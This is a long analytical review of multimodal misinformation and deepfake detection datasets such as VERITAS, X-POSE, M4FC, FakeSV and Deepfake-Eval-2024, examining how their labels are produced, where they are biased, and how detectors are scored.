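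The need for evidence could also skew the records towards some kinds of deception. Fact-checks that mention a reverse image search nearly always report that it succeeded. Dufour and colleagues suspect that fact-checkers leave unsuccessful searches out of their articles. Some fact-checkers may abandon a claim when they can't trace the picture. If so, the records would contain too many old photos with false captions, which a search can often expose in minutes, and too few pictures of uncertain origin. Fact-checkers don't always mention that a picture is AI-generated, and AMMeBa's raters didn't record it as AI-generated in those cases.

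The records also depend on which organisations supply them. Ten of the 166 websites in AMMeBa supplied about 58% of its fact-checks. In VERITAS, the news agency AFP accounts for 24.8% of the claims and no other organisation for more than 6%, so a change in one agency's priorities could look like a change in misinformation worldwide. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been testing Cunliffe-Jones's model for choosing which claims to check. If many adopt it, harmful claims will become more common in the records even if nothing changes online.

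Deleted posts also distort the records, because AMMeBa's raters classified an image only if they could still open the original post or an archived copy. VERITAS has the same problem, and the posts behind its older claims have had more time to disappear. That could distort the trend in AI-generated media, though it isn't clear in which direction.

Fact-checkers rarely publish articles about claims that turn out to be true. Rothermel and colleagues estimate that about 0.3% of the reviews concern claims that are acceptable as presented. The records therefore contain almost no examples of ordinary true posts, which a benchmark needs to measure false alarms.

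These problems affect some findings more than others. The findings that video and pictures with words in them are common are probably safe as broad descriptions, at least for English. Fact-checkers would have to favor video very strongly for it to be uncommon in real misinformation, and nothing suggests that they prefer pictures with words in them. The exact ranking of deceptions and the 25% figure for AI-generated media are less secure. The rise in AI-generated media is more believable than its level, because a constant preference among fact-checkers can't produce a rise by itself.

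### What data from platforms would add

Platforms hold the information fact-checkers lack: how many posts exist in total, how many people saw each one and which ones the platform deleted. With a random sample of posts, researchers could estimate how common misinformation is and how much of it fact-checkers never review. View counts would also show whether a rare kind of deception reaches more people than a common one.

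A few studies have started with images circulating on platforms. Dufour and colleagues describe one in which Yang, Davis and Hindman annotated a random sample of political images from Facebook and found that many contained misinformation. The main types were doctored images, memes with misleading text, images attached to misleading posts and images consisting only of text. These are close to AMMeBa's categories, which is some evidence that fact-checkers don't overlook a whole kind of deception. Another team searched public WhatsApp groups before elections in Brazil and India for images that fact-checkers had already examined. This method shows how known falsehoods spread but can't find ones that fact-checkers missed.

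*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) compares AI-generated and other misinformation among 91,452 misleading posts that X users flagged through Community Notes between January 2023 and January 2025. A language model labelled the posts by topic, sentiment, believability and harmfulness. The sample doesn't depend on fact-checkers' priorities, but users write notes only on posts they see and care about.

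A random sample would avoid both kinds of selection, but labeling it would take a lot of work. If one post in a hundred were misleading, annotators would have to check 10,000 posts to find about 100 examples. A platform could reduce the work by sampling widely viewed posts more heavily and then weighting the results to correct for this. It would need view counts for every post in the pool.

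## Who labels the data and what the labels leave out

Most research teams cannot afford to check 10,000 posts one by one, so dataset builders have looked for cheaper sources of labels, such as the forum where a post appeared, a language model's output, volunteers' notes, or published articles by professional fact-checkers.

### Labels from the subreddit

*Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (2025) gives Fakeddit as an example of the move to weak labels. Nakamura and colleagues gave each post three labels, from sets of two, three and six categories. All three labels depend only on the subreddit, so the six-way label involves no more checking than "true" or "fake", even though it looks much more informative. If someone posted a hoax photo in "mildlyinteresting", it would count as true in all three versions.

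### Labels from GPT-4o

In *VLDBench Evaluating Multimodal Disinformation with Regulatory Alignment*, Raza, Vayani and colleagues (2025) collected 31,339 news articles with their main images, published between May 2023 and September 2024, and used GPT-4o to label them. GPT-4o judged each article three times as "likely" or "unlikely" disinformation, and the majority answer became the label. It labelled the text alone and the text with the image, which gave 62,678 labelled samples. A team of 22 experts then reviewed the labels and GPT-4o's reasons for them.

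The share of articles labeled "likely disinformation", 57.1%, is hard to believe for a dataset whose 58 sources include Reuters, AP, the CBC and The Guardian. Raza and colleagues define disinformation as misleading or manipulated information intentionally created or spread to deceive, harm or influence people. GPT-4o had only each article and its photo, which don't usually reveal what the writer intended.

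The expert review probably couldn't correct this. The experts spent over 500 hours on it. If that is the total for the whole team, they had roughly 29 seconds per sample, or about a minute per pair if they reviewed both versions of an article together. The articles average 1,169 words, which most people need four or five minutes to read, let alone check.

Raza and colleagues report an agreement of 0.78 between annotators, measured with Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

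kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each answered "likely" for 57.1% of the samples, they would agree by chance on 0.571² + 0.429² = 51% of them. A kappa of 0.78 would then mean that they agreed on about 89%. That is high, but the reviewers all started from GPT-4o's label and explanation, so two of them could agree just by accepting that label.

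VLDBench therefore mostly tests whether a detector classifies news articles the way GPT-4o does. Researchers still use it to test disinformation detection. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026), for example, includes all 31,339 article-image pairs as one of its three benchmarks.

### Labels from Community Notes

Papadopoulos and colleagues labelled the posts in X-POSE using the judgements of X users, who answer standard questions about a post when they write a Community Note on it. They counted a post as true if the note's writer had marked it as factually correct, not satire and not outdated, and as misinformation if the writer had marked a factual error or missing context. In both cases the note had to cite sources marked as trustworthy. The dataset has 5,704 posts from 2017 to 2025, with 2,881 labelled true and 2,823 labelled misinformation. About 85% are in English.

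One person's answers thus decide each label. To estimate how far to trust them, the researchers used other people's ratings of the note:

helpfulness = 100 × helpful votes / (helpful votes + unhelpful votes)

A note without votes gets a helpfulness score of zero. One post in the dataset joked that a US president speaking behind a bulletproof screen looked frozen in an ice cube. A user added a note with the date of the photo. Seven people found the note helpful and 185 didn't, so its score is 7/192, or 3.6%. The post is labelled "misinformation", which Papadopoulos and colleagues consider wrong because the post was a joke. Their detector, TRENT, classified it as "factually correct", a reasonable answer that was marked as an error.

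The note on the Columbia post had six helpful votes and no unhelpful ones, which gives 100%. But the formula ignores the number of votes, so six out of six scores higher than 185 out of 192. Six votes are weak evidence of a consensus. Even if the raters were a random sample of X users, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who would find the note helpful would reach down to about 61%. People also rate the note, not the label, so they may reject a note on a true post just because they see no need for one.

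TRENT does better on the posts with higher agreement:

| Posts in the test | Number | TRENT's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 557 | 63.1% |
| Helpfulness of at least 80% | 200 | 67.4% |
| Helpfulness of at least 90% | 120 | 70.8% |

One explanation is that many of the other labels are wrong. Suppose a detector is right with probability *a*, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong, independently of the detector's mistakes. The detector matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

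*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *a* − *e*(2*a* − 1)

This estimate assumes that TRENT's true accuracy is 70.8% on all posts, that the 120 high-agreement labels are all correct, and that macro-F1 is close to accuracy. For the measured score to fall to 63.1%, *e* must then be 0.077/0.416, or about 0.19, which means nearly one label in five in the full test would have to be wrong. That error rate is high but possible for labels that depend on one volunteer.

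The other explanation is that posts with high agreement are easier. Raters are likely to agree on a note that names the building in a photo, and a detector can find the same fact with a search. Raters are more likely to disagree about a post that leaves out context, and the evidence for such a post is also harder to interpret. Chance could also contribute, because a score on 120 posts has a standard error of about four percentage points.

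However, wrong labels can't explain most of TRENT's remaining errors. It gets almost 30% of even the 120 highest-agreement posts wrong, and it is unlikely that that many of their labels are mistaken. The low scores on X-POSE therefore reflect hard posts as well as noisy labels. Professional fact-checkers could relabel a sample of the low-agreement posts, without seeing the notes, to find out how much each contributes.

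Noisy labels did less harm in training, where having more posts helped more than having cleaner labels. When Papadopoulos and colleagues trained TRENT only on the 1,015 posts with at least 90% helpfulness, its score on the high-agreement test fell from 70.8% to 66.4%.

### Labels from professional fact-checks

Professional fact-checkers spend much longer on each claim and publish their reasons, but they write articles, so dataset builders have to extract the claim, verdict, date and origin of the image from the text. For M4FC, Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this with articles from 22 organisations in 17 countries.

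The researchers then asked crowd workers to check up to 20 articles per organisation, with two people on each. They excluded 33 of the 79 workers for failing too many attention checks. The remaining workers judged that GPT-4o had extracted 99.3% of the verdicts correctly but only 86.2% of the claim dates. Agreement between them was low for some fields, so the researchers checked the whole test set themselves and found only 0.7% of the labels partly or wholly wrong. The crowd workers had marked many correct labels as errors, so in this case their check was less reliable than the model's extraction.

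This kind of validation only establishes that the dataset matches the fact-check. If the fact-checker made a mistake, the label repeats it.

### Evidence as questions and answers

Evidence annotation records the sources and reasoning behind a label, which a verdict alone doesn't show. X-POSE has no such record, because software searched for the articles and picked out the excerpts. For 919 of the posts, the software found nothing relevant.

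The presentation *AVerImaTeC* describes a dataset of 1,297 image-text claims for which crowd workers did record the evidence. They started from fact-checkers' articles and broke each verification into a series of questions, which they answered with evidence from the web. For the Columbia post, the record might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone report this slogan at another university? | Yes, on steps at the University of Ottawa | Student newspaper's X post, 1 May |
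| What number is on the building? | 550 | Macklemore's video, 6 May |
| Which Ottawa university building has that number? | Tabaret Hall, 550 Cumberland Street | University address list |

The annotators could use only sources from before the claim, which rules out the two fact-checks of the Columbia photo. They also checked in two stages whether the answers were enough to support the verdict. Without the last row of the table, for example, a reader would know the number on the building but not which building it was.

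Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, report an average of about three question-answer pairs per claim. Annotators redid about 15% of the claims in the training and development sets and 9.4% of those in the test set. In a separate consistency study, agreement on the verdicts had a kappa of 0.742. That is fairly good, but annotators who agree on a verdict may still record different evidence for it.

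Those different routes complicate scoring. In a competition that Cao and colleagues organised on the dataset, a correct verdict counted only if the system had also found enough of the annotators' evidence. A language model compared the two sets of evidence, and the system needed a recall of at least 0.3. Finding one piece of the annotators' evidence is enough if they recorded three (0.33), but not if they recorded four (0.25). A system that recognised Tabaret Hall from a street-view photo could get no credit for a correct, well-supported answer because the annotators hadn't recorded that photo.

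The organisers also supplied a store of web pages so that teams didn't have to pay for searches. It includes decoys, which the organisers found by changing names, dates and events in the search queries. One team found that some of the stored pages were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices. Collecting the pages again with better software gave the team 24.4% more text evidence about the test claims. A team that used the original store could therefore have failed because it lacked evidence the organisers believed they had provided.

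The dataset has few true claims. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted 17, which matches the number in the public training and development sets, but the hidden test set has about 49 more.

### Six tasks in M4FC

M4FC has labels for several steps of a fact-check. It contains 4,982 images and 6,980 claims in ten languages, though each claim is available in only one or two of them.

| Task | What the system must work out | Examples |
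|---|---|---|
| Visual claim extraction | The claim made in a screenshot of a post, as an English sentence | 3,840 |
| Claimant intent prediction | The poster's purpose, such as sarcasm or support for a politician | 1,754 |
| Fake image detection | Whether the image is authentic | 4,954 |
| Image contextualisation | The image's source, date, place, people and event, and why someone made it | 4,720 |
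| Location verification | Whether a map or satellite view matches the photo | 195 |
| Verdict prediction | Whether the claim is true | 4,955 |

The location task copies a step that fact-checkers take but earlier datasets left out. In one example, a photo shows a canal bridge above a road junction. The satellite view of the Sart Canal Bridge has the same road layout, while another candidate, the Ringvaart aqueduct, crosses a four-lane highway, which rules it out. Few claims allow this kind of check, because the photo must be taken outdoors at a known spot.

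Geng and colleagues used these labels to test which step matters most for the verdict. GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 71.9% with only the image and the claim. Web pages from a reverse image search raised this to 77.6%, and the correct details of the image's origin raised it to 88.9%. This makes sense because a model given the fact that a photo is from Ottawa needs little else to reject a claim that puts it in New York. A detector that fails on such claims has usually failed to identify the photo's origin, but a dataset with only true-or-false labels can't show this.

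### Sources linked to reasoning in RW-Post

*RW-Post* links each point of the fact-checker's reasoning to its source. The dataset started from 13,000 Snopes articles. GPT-4o extracted the original post, the fact-checker's main points and the evidence for each point, with a web address. The main dataset has 1,520 posts.

The links are useful because a verdict alone doesn't show whether a system found the right evidence. For example, one post claimed that a photo showed 26 corrupt Chinese politicians shortly before their execution. The fact-checker rated the claim false and traced the photo to Getty Images, whose caption describes a sentencing rally for convicted criminals in Wenzhou in 2004. The researchers' own system, AgentFact, also answered "false", but its evidence was a Getty search page titled "3,619 Death Row Inmate Stock Photos" and a general article about China's anti-corruption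 campaign, neither of which identifies the photo.

RW-Post has three test settings. In the closed-book setting, the model receives only the post. In the evidence-bounded setting, it also gets the fact-checker's evidence, and in the open-web setting, it has to search for itself. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, an older model, with three possible verdicts:

| Setting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | 30.4% |
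| Open-web, as part of AgentFact | 48.7% |
| Evidence-bounded | 68.8% |

The comparison isn't exact, since AgentFact adds planning and image analysis to the model. Still, the gap of about 20 points between the last two rows suggests that finding evidence was a large part of the difficulty. The evidence-bounded score is also inflated, because the fact-checker has already discarded everything irrelevant. The open-web setting excludes major fact-checking sites and anything published on or after the date of the fact-check. But articles published between the post and the fact-check remain, so some temporal leakage is possible.

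The extraction was less reliable than the reasoning. In a check of 100 articles, GPT-4o found the right link to the original post in 76.4% of the cases that had one, and most of its errors were missed links. Three annotators rated 40 samples on a scale from 0 to 1, and the dataset's explanations scored 0.97 for sound reasoning and 1.00 for correct use of evidence.

### One label for several faults

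Fact-checkers use many different ratings, from "half true" to "three Pinocchios", so dataset builders usually merge them. RW-Post reduces more than ten Snopes ratings to five. Its "False" category includes "Miscaptioned", "Fake", "Scam" and "Legend", so it covers both authentic photos with wrong captions and doctored photos. "Mostly True" and "Mostly False" both become "Mixture", which the main test excludes along with outdated claims.

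A single verdict merges authenticity, context and truth, which Rothermel and colleagues rate separately in VERITAS, along with completeness. Each rating runs from −1 (clearly negative) through 0 (not enough information) to 1 (clearly positive). An overall score, which they call integrity, is the lowest of the ratings for context, truth and completeness. Here are four cases with invented ratings:

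| Claim | Authentic | In context | True | Complete | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Ottawa steps, presented as Columbia | 1 | −1 | not rated | not rated | −1 |
| A genuine photo of a senator with an invented quotation | 1 | 1 | −1 | not rated | −1 |
| A genuine photo of a full stadium and a correct attendance figure, without mentioning that the tickets were free | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
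| An AI-generated picture of a flood, presented as AI-generated | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A conventional dataset would probably label the first two simply "false". The third might be "true" or "misleading", depending on the fact-checker. Authenticity isn't part of the integrity score because, as the last row shows, an artificial picture deceives nobody if the caption describes it honestly.

Four language models read the fact-check and give the ratings, which the software averages. It discards claims on which the ratings differ by more than 1. Each model also writes a justification, and another model summarises the justifications.

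The scale allows for uncertainty, but only 94 of the 25,000 claims in the finished dataset have an integrity score in the uncertain range, between −1/3 and 1/3. Fact-checkers rarely publish articles about claims they can't resolve, and the filters remove some of the doubtful cases that remain. In practice, the scale matters more for the detector's answers than for the labels.

Taking the lowest rating can also give true news too low a score. Under the VERITAS rules, a picture that is only loosely related to the text should get 0 for context. A true news item with a stock photo of a syringe would then have an integrity of at most 0, the score for items whose truth is unknown. The software removes irrelevant pictures at an earlier stage, which should prevent most such cases.

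### How VERITAS scores mistakes

The mean squared error that Rothermel and colleagues use is the average of the squared differences between the detector's scores and the correct ones:

MSE = average of (detector's score − correct score)²

If a claim's integrity is −1 and the detector predicts 1, the difference is 2 and the penalty is its square, 4. A prediction of 0 has a penalty of 1, and a prediction of −2/3 has a penalty of 1/9. One complete reversal among 22 otherwise perfect ratings gives a mean error of 4/22 = 0.18, which is also the error of the best model that Rothermel and colleagues tested on claims from early 2026. A program that always predicts 0 has an error of about 1.

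The same error can result from very different behaviour. Suppose two detectors each rate 100 claims whose correct scores are all 1 or −1:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect answers | 95 | 80 |
| Answers of 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Complete reversals | 5 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Mean squared error | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Mean squared error penalizes one reversed verdict as much as four answers of "don't know". This makes sense for a newsroom, where a person can look into unresolved claims but might publish a confident mistake. A platform with no human reviewers might prefer detector A. Rothermel and colleagues report both measures, which lets users decide.

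### Agreement with human annotators

To validate the automatic ratings, Rothermel and colleagues had at least two people rate each of 204 claims by the same procedure. The first annotators were 12 people with graduate-level education in computer science. For a second round, the researchers recruited 46 people online, of whom 24 passed a ten-question test and a review of their work. These are the differences between the human and automatic ratings:

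| Rating | Mean squared error | Same side of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.285 | 72.8% |
| Context | 0.121 | 91.3% |
| Truth | 0.021 | 97.8% |
| Completeness | 0.030 | 99.1% |
| Integrity | 0.034 | 97.5% |

The last column gives the share of cases in which people and software chose the same label (negative, uncertain or positive). The error of 0.034 for integrity is equivalent to one reversal in about 118 ratings. Combining four models reduced the error, which ranged from 0.042 to 0.076 for the individual models.

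The overall verdicts therefore look reliable as summaries of the fact-checks. But the annotators had read the same fact-checking articles as the models, so their agreement isn't evidence that the fact-checkers were right. The researchers also dropped some human ratings that differed by more than 1, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

The ratings for authenticity and context, which should show what is wrong with a picture, are less reliable. Some cases are ambiguous, such as an unaltered video of a staged scene, but in others the software made a mistake. When a picture was only loosely related to the claim, the software sometimes rated the text instead of the picture's context. The overall verdict was often still correct, but the software had marked the wrong part of the claim as the problem. Researchers measuring how often detectors miss out-of-context images should first check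 a sample of these ratings by hand.

### Cleaned claims or raw posts

Dataset builders also have to decide what text to give the detector. Many posts make little sense by themselves. "Look what they've done now!" above a photo could refer to almost anything, so two annotators might check different claims and reach different verdicts. The text that fact-checkers supply in ClaimReview isn't always better, because it may be an incomplete sentence, omit the picture or give away the verdict.

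Rothermel and colleagues therefore had language models rewrite each claim as a complete statement of no more than 70 words. AVerImaTeC's claims are also self-contained. This makes the test fairer, because every detector checks the same claim and a wrong answer is more likely to mean that the detector checked the claim badly than that it misunderstood it. Human evaluators found problems with only about 5.1% of the VERITAS claims, mostly missing images or videos.

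Papadopoulos and colleagues object that cleaned claims don't reflect how people write on social media. A detector on a platform receives the post as written, with its slang, jokes and missing context. The ice-cube joke would look like a serious false claim if someone rewrote it as "The president was frozen in a block of ice".

Cleaning can also make detection easier. The models that rewrite claims for VERITAS have access to the fact-checking article, so their rewrites can reveal which detail turned out to matter. For example, rewriting the Columbia post as "This photo shows steps at Columbia University" would point the detector to the location.

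When Geng and colleagues replaced the claims in M4FC with ones that a model had extracted from screenshots, GPT-4o mini's F1 for the verdict fell from 71.9% to 61.7%. They also examined 50 claims extracted by Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of the models they tried, and found that 38 were accurate, nine lacked some outside knowledge and three missed the sarcasm. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a benchmark with only cleaned claims can't measure that.

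The two approaches overlap, because the software that collects evidence for X-POSE also begins by rewriting each post as a self-contained claim. But a bad rewrite there can lead the detector to the wrong answer, as it would on a platform, and lower its score. Cleaned claims are better for testing whether a detector can weigh evidence, while raw posts are better for predicting how it will perform in use. A dataset that keeps the original post beside the cleaned claim, as RW-Post does, can serve both purposes. Builders can write a cleaned claim from a post later, but they can't reconstruct a deleted post from its claim.

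## Video and deepfake benchmarks

Labelling a video takes longer than labelling a photo, because someone has to watch it. Of the seven earlier datasets of fake news videos compared in *FakeSV* (Qi, Bu and colleagues, 2022), five had fewer than 1,000 items.

Short videos also have more parts to check. A video can have a title, on-screen text, speech, music and several shots, and the falsehood may be in only one of them. Apps such as TikTok include editing tools, so both honest and dishonest videos contain cuts and added text, and signs of editing do little to distinguish them. The Chinese apps that Qi and colleagues studied have no equivalent of the retweet. People instead edit a video and upload it again, usually without naming the source, which makes the original hard to trace.

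Qi and colleagues also found that automatic speech transcription worked poorly on videos with noise, music or dialect. This had a limited effect, because annotators needed the on-screen text for 90% of the videos and extra speech text for only 2%. The proportions could be very different in datasets where few videos have subtitles.

Long videos are hard for detectors as well as people, because vision-language models usually receive a selection of still frames. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a video that opens and closes on the same accident scene, first to introduce the accident and then to show the rescue. Software that skips similar-looking frames may drop one of the two scenes. In the paper's pilot study of FakeSV, 93.4% of the videos posed this or a related problem. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise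 observe in *FactGuard* that the decisive evidence in a long video often occupies a few short segments.

Most dataset builders have avoided long videos, and the three main collections below include none longer than five minutes. Builders also cannot rely on videos staying online, and WarClaim has missing entries for this reason.

### FakeSV and its successors

Qi and colleagues started from 99,970 articles on Chinese fact-checking sites, published between 2011 and January 2022. They extracted 854 descriptions of rumours that involved video and searched for them on Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and its competitor Kuaishou. Nine postgraduates labelled 11,603 videos as fake, real, debunking or other. The final dataset has 1,827 fake videos, 1,827 real ones and 1,884 that debunk a rumour.

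The annotation took about 85 hours, which is about 26 seconds per video if that is the total for all nine people, or about four minutes if each of them worked 85 hours. The annotators could label a video "real" only after finding an official news report of the event. This is a sensible safeguard, but it excludes true eyewitness footage of events that no official outlet covered, where a detector's false alarms could do the most damage.

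The real and fake videos differ in ways that a model can detect without checking their claims. Most real videos come from verified accounts, unlike most fake ones. Fake videos also have shorter titles, and 18% of them attracted comments such as "Fake!", compared with 4% of real ones. BERT, a standard text model, scored 76.8% using only the title and on-screen text. SV-FEND, the detector introduced with the dataset, also used the frames, sound, comments and publisher's profile, but scored only 79.3%. BERT's advantage over guessing was therefore about nine-tenths of SV-FEND's.

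SV-FEND did slightly better, at 81.1%, when Qi and colleagues trained it on older videos and tested it on newer ones. They attribute this to recurring rumours, including one that reappears around the mid-autumn festival. A detector can recognise such rumours from its training data. This is useful because new fake videos appeared after the debunking for 39% of the rumours that had a debunking video, but it doesn't help with new rumours. SV-FEND missed a video of a police drill whose title presented the drill as an emergency by West Lake in Hangzhou. The footage doesn't contradict the title, so a detector would need outside information to recognise that the title is false.

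FakeTT is a later, similar collection of English-language videos from TikTok. *Multimodal Fake News Video Explanation Generation* (2025) adds explanations of why a video is false. *Fact-R1* (2025) introduces FakeVV, which has more than 100,000 video-text pairs and records which person, place or other entity the researchers changed to make each false pair. This makes the labels precise, but the false pairs are synthetic and share the weaknesses of the name swaps in older image datasets.

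### What a system with web search learned from FakeSV

The 2026 paper by Luo and colleagues introduces a detection system, not a dataset. One copy of GPT-4o checks a video for contradictions and signs of manipulation, and another searches the web for evidence. A small neural network, called the judge, then combines their answers with the video's frames and text.

The complete system correctly classified 85.6% of the FakeSV test videos and 86.6% of those in FakeTT. Without the evidence checker, accuracy fell to 79.9% and 80.3%, so searching seems to help. Some of that gain could come from an information leak, because every rumour in FakeSV comes from a published fact-check that a live search might find.

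Luo and colleagues also published how often each combination of answers occurred, which makes it possible to work out how the two checkers did by themselves:

| | FakeSV (542 videos) | FakeTT (299 videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Content checker | 69.6% | 60.9% |
| Evidence checker | 66.4% | 61.5% |
| Complete system | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| Always giving the more common label | 56.1% | 66.9% |

On FakeTT, each checker did worse than a program that always answers "real". Much of the system's success came from the judge, which overruled both checkers on 62 of the 299 FakeTT videos and was right about 51 of them. On FakeSV, it overruled both on 104 videos and was right about 70.

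The judge has an advantage because it was trained on other videos from the same dataset. Luo and colleagues say they chose a trained network partly because it can capture "dataset-specific distribution biases", such as particular turns of phrase. These shortcuts may not exist on another platform or in later videos.

This also undermines the explanations, which consist of the two checkers' reasoning. The judge overruled both checkers on about a fifth of the videos in each dataset, and in those cases the user gets a verdict with two arguments for the opposite verdict. A language model nevertheless rated the FakeTT explanations 4.90 out of 5 for soundness. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings don't establish whether an explanation reflects the final decision.

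### Reasons, words and moments: TRUE and GroundLie360

Two English-language datasets include more than a verdict for each video. Both use videos that Snopes investigated between 2016 and 2024, and five researchers worked on both, so the datasets probably share many videos.

*Pioneering Explainable Video Fact-Checking with a New Dataset* (Niu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents TRUE, a dataset of 1,097 true and 1,828 false videos. Each entry includes the claim, the transcript, the evidence from the Snopes article and the reasons for the rating. One claim is that a video shows an F-18 fighter jet breaking the sound barrier at an air show. The footage is genuine, but the plane stayed below the speed of sound, and the cone of cloud around it was a natural effect.

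Language models produced two versions of the reasons, one by extracting passages from the article and one by summarising it. Annotators checked 27 samples and judged 92.3% of the summaries accurate, but only 70.9% of the extracts. The extracts covered 33.7% of the article's reasons. The summaries are therefore the better reference for scoring a detector's explanation, though the check covered only 27 samples from a dataset of 2,925.

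TRUE's two main labels also combine Snopes ratings that mean different things. "True" includes 199 videos rated "Correct Attribution", which means that someone really said the words in question, not that the words are true. "False" includes 305 videos rated "Mixture".

*A New Dataset and Benchmark for Grounding Multimodal Misinformation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GroundLie360, a dataset of 995 true and 1,049 false videos. Annotators labelled each false video with one or more of six types of fault, then marked the words, moments or parts of the picture where the faults occur. The last column of the table below gives the F1 score of the researchers' own system, FakeMark, at finding those places.

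| Fault | What annotators mark | FakeMark's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| False title | The false words | 39.6% |
| False speech | The false words in the transcript | 12.0% |
| Contradictory content | Words that the footage contradicts | 8.9% |
| Unsupported content | Words that the footage doesn't support | 18.0% |
| Misleading edit | The cuts | 2.4% |
| Altered or generated footage | The time span and the area of the picture | 17.2% (time span only) |

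Human annotators agreed with each other much better. Yang and colleagues measured agreement as the overlap between two annotators' marks divided by the total the two marks covered. If one annotator marks seconds 10 to 20 and the other marks 12 to 22, the overlap is 8 seconds out of 12, or 0.67. Average agreement was 0.74 for words, 0.84 for time spans and 0.98 for areas of the picture.

FakeMark is a weak test of what is possible. It uses GPT-4o mini and a small vision-language model that processes only 16 frames at a time, so it can easily miss a misleading cut. Its errors also accumulate, because it can't locate a fault in a video it has already classified as true. On the simpler task of classifying videos as true or false, it scored 62.9%, compared with 76.1% for an older detector trained on the dataset. That detector's score doesn't show whether it detected the false part of a video,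 but these annotations make it possible to check.

More than 60% of the false videos have two faults, often a false title and footage that doesn't support it. Where footage is altered, the changes usually take up less than half of the video and a small part of the frame.

### EVID-Bench and its filter

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) in Beijing took the opposite approach and commissioned false videos. For *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, they recruited nine professional editors to alter real footage, for example by cutting out the provocation before a fight or splicing two events together. The researchers also used generative tools to swap faces, change objects and insert invented scenes. The resulting benchmark, EVID-Bench, has 222 videos with nine kinds of manipulation.

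The detector has to search the web for the original footage and explain what is false. Each video has three to five points to find, and a video counts as fully explained only if the system finds them all. GPT-5.5, the best of nine models, found 61.4% of the points and fully explained 43.24% of the videos. The percentages for each kind of manipulation translate into these counts:

| Group | Videos | Fully explained by GPT-5.5 |
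|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content in real footage | 72 | 4 (5.6%) |
| Edits to one source | 75 | 37 (49.3%) |
| Footage from several sources | 75 | 55 (73.3%) |
| Total | 222 | 96 (43.2%) |

The overall score depends heavily on the mix of videos. If 10% were AI-generated and the other two groups made up 45% each, the same performance on each group would give a score of about 56%.

It also depends on how Yu and colleagues filtered the videos. They showed each candidate to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without web search. They kept an AI-generated fake only if neither model detected it, and an edited video only if both models accepted its false story. They revised or discarded the rest.

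For the AI-generated fakes, this removes everything that the two models could catch by eye. Suppose a model catches a share *c* of all candidates without searching and a share *s* of the remainder with a search. Its success on all the candidates would be

*c* + (1 − *c*)*s*

but the benchmark measures only *s*. With *s* at 5.6%, a model that caught half the candidates by eye would have an overall success rate of 52.8%, and one that caught none would have 5.6%. The low score therefore shows that searching rarely rescues a model that has already been fooled. It doesn't show how often AI-generated videos fool the model in the first place.

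The filter probably matters less for the edited videos. Every frame in them is real, so the edits often can't be seen without the original, and a search would have been needed even without the filter.

Filtering with two of the nine tested models could also have distorted the ranking, since the test contains only videos that those two had misjudged. GPT-5.5 still came first and Gemini 3.1 Pro third, so any handicap was too small to reverse the order at the top. Yu and colleagues point out that future models may detect some of these fakes without searching, which would make the filter less effective.

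Three researchers with editing experience and access to search fully explained 37.0% of the videos in a 54-video subset. They did worst on footage from several sources (27.8%), the group on which GPT-5.5 did best. The three models tested wrongly flagged between 5% and 16.7% of 60 authentic videos.

Like most synthetic samples, the videos in EVID-Bench have reliable labels. No fact-checker has written about them, so a system can't find the verdict by searching. But the benchmark includes roughly equal numbers of each kind by design, so the mix doesn't reflect what people share. The topics include sports, product reviews and daily life, but there is no politics category. The original footage is also online, whereas the source of a real rumour may be private or deleted. EVID-Bench is a good test of whether a system can find original footage and compare it with an altered copy, but its scores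 can't be used to predict how many misleading videos the system would catch on TikTok.

### Deepfakes collected from circulation

Deepfake detectors have the narrower task of identifying media generated or altered with AI. Researchers have usually tested them on fakes made in laboratories. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead uses media that people found suspicious during 2024. Most came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service popular with journalists, and some came from posts that Community Notes had flagged. The dataset has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites and in 52 languages, although 78.7% of it is in English.

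The researchers measured performance mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real item. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages for three freely available detectors of each type:

| Media | AUC on older test sets | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 |

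Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their published scores give a fall of about 41% for video. Percentages understate the problem because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that falls from 1 to 0.5 has lost only half of its AUC but is no better than guessing.

Commercial detectors did better, with the best correctly classifying 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio clips. The audio figure is biased upward because the annotators labelled some doubtful clips fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. Training on part of the new dataset raised the best free video detector's accuracy to 75%, so unrepresentative training data seems to explain much of the original failure.

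Some of the errors involve features that are common online but rare in laboratory datasets. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake. Even after training on the new data, audio detectors did about 18% worse on clips with background music, and image detectors did 9% worse on pictures with text on them.

The dataset isn't a random sample of deepfakes either. People tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves, so it is probably harder than average. The researchers discarded anything they couldn't label and anything without a realistic face, such as a generated picture of an empty flooded street. They estimate that human analysts reach at least 90% accuracy because a second reviewer disagreed with fewer than 10% of the labels. However, two reviewers can make the same mistake.

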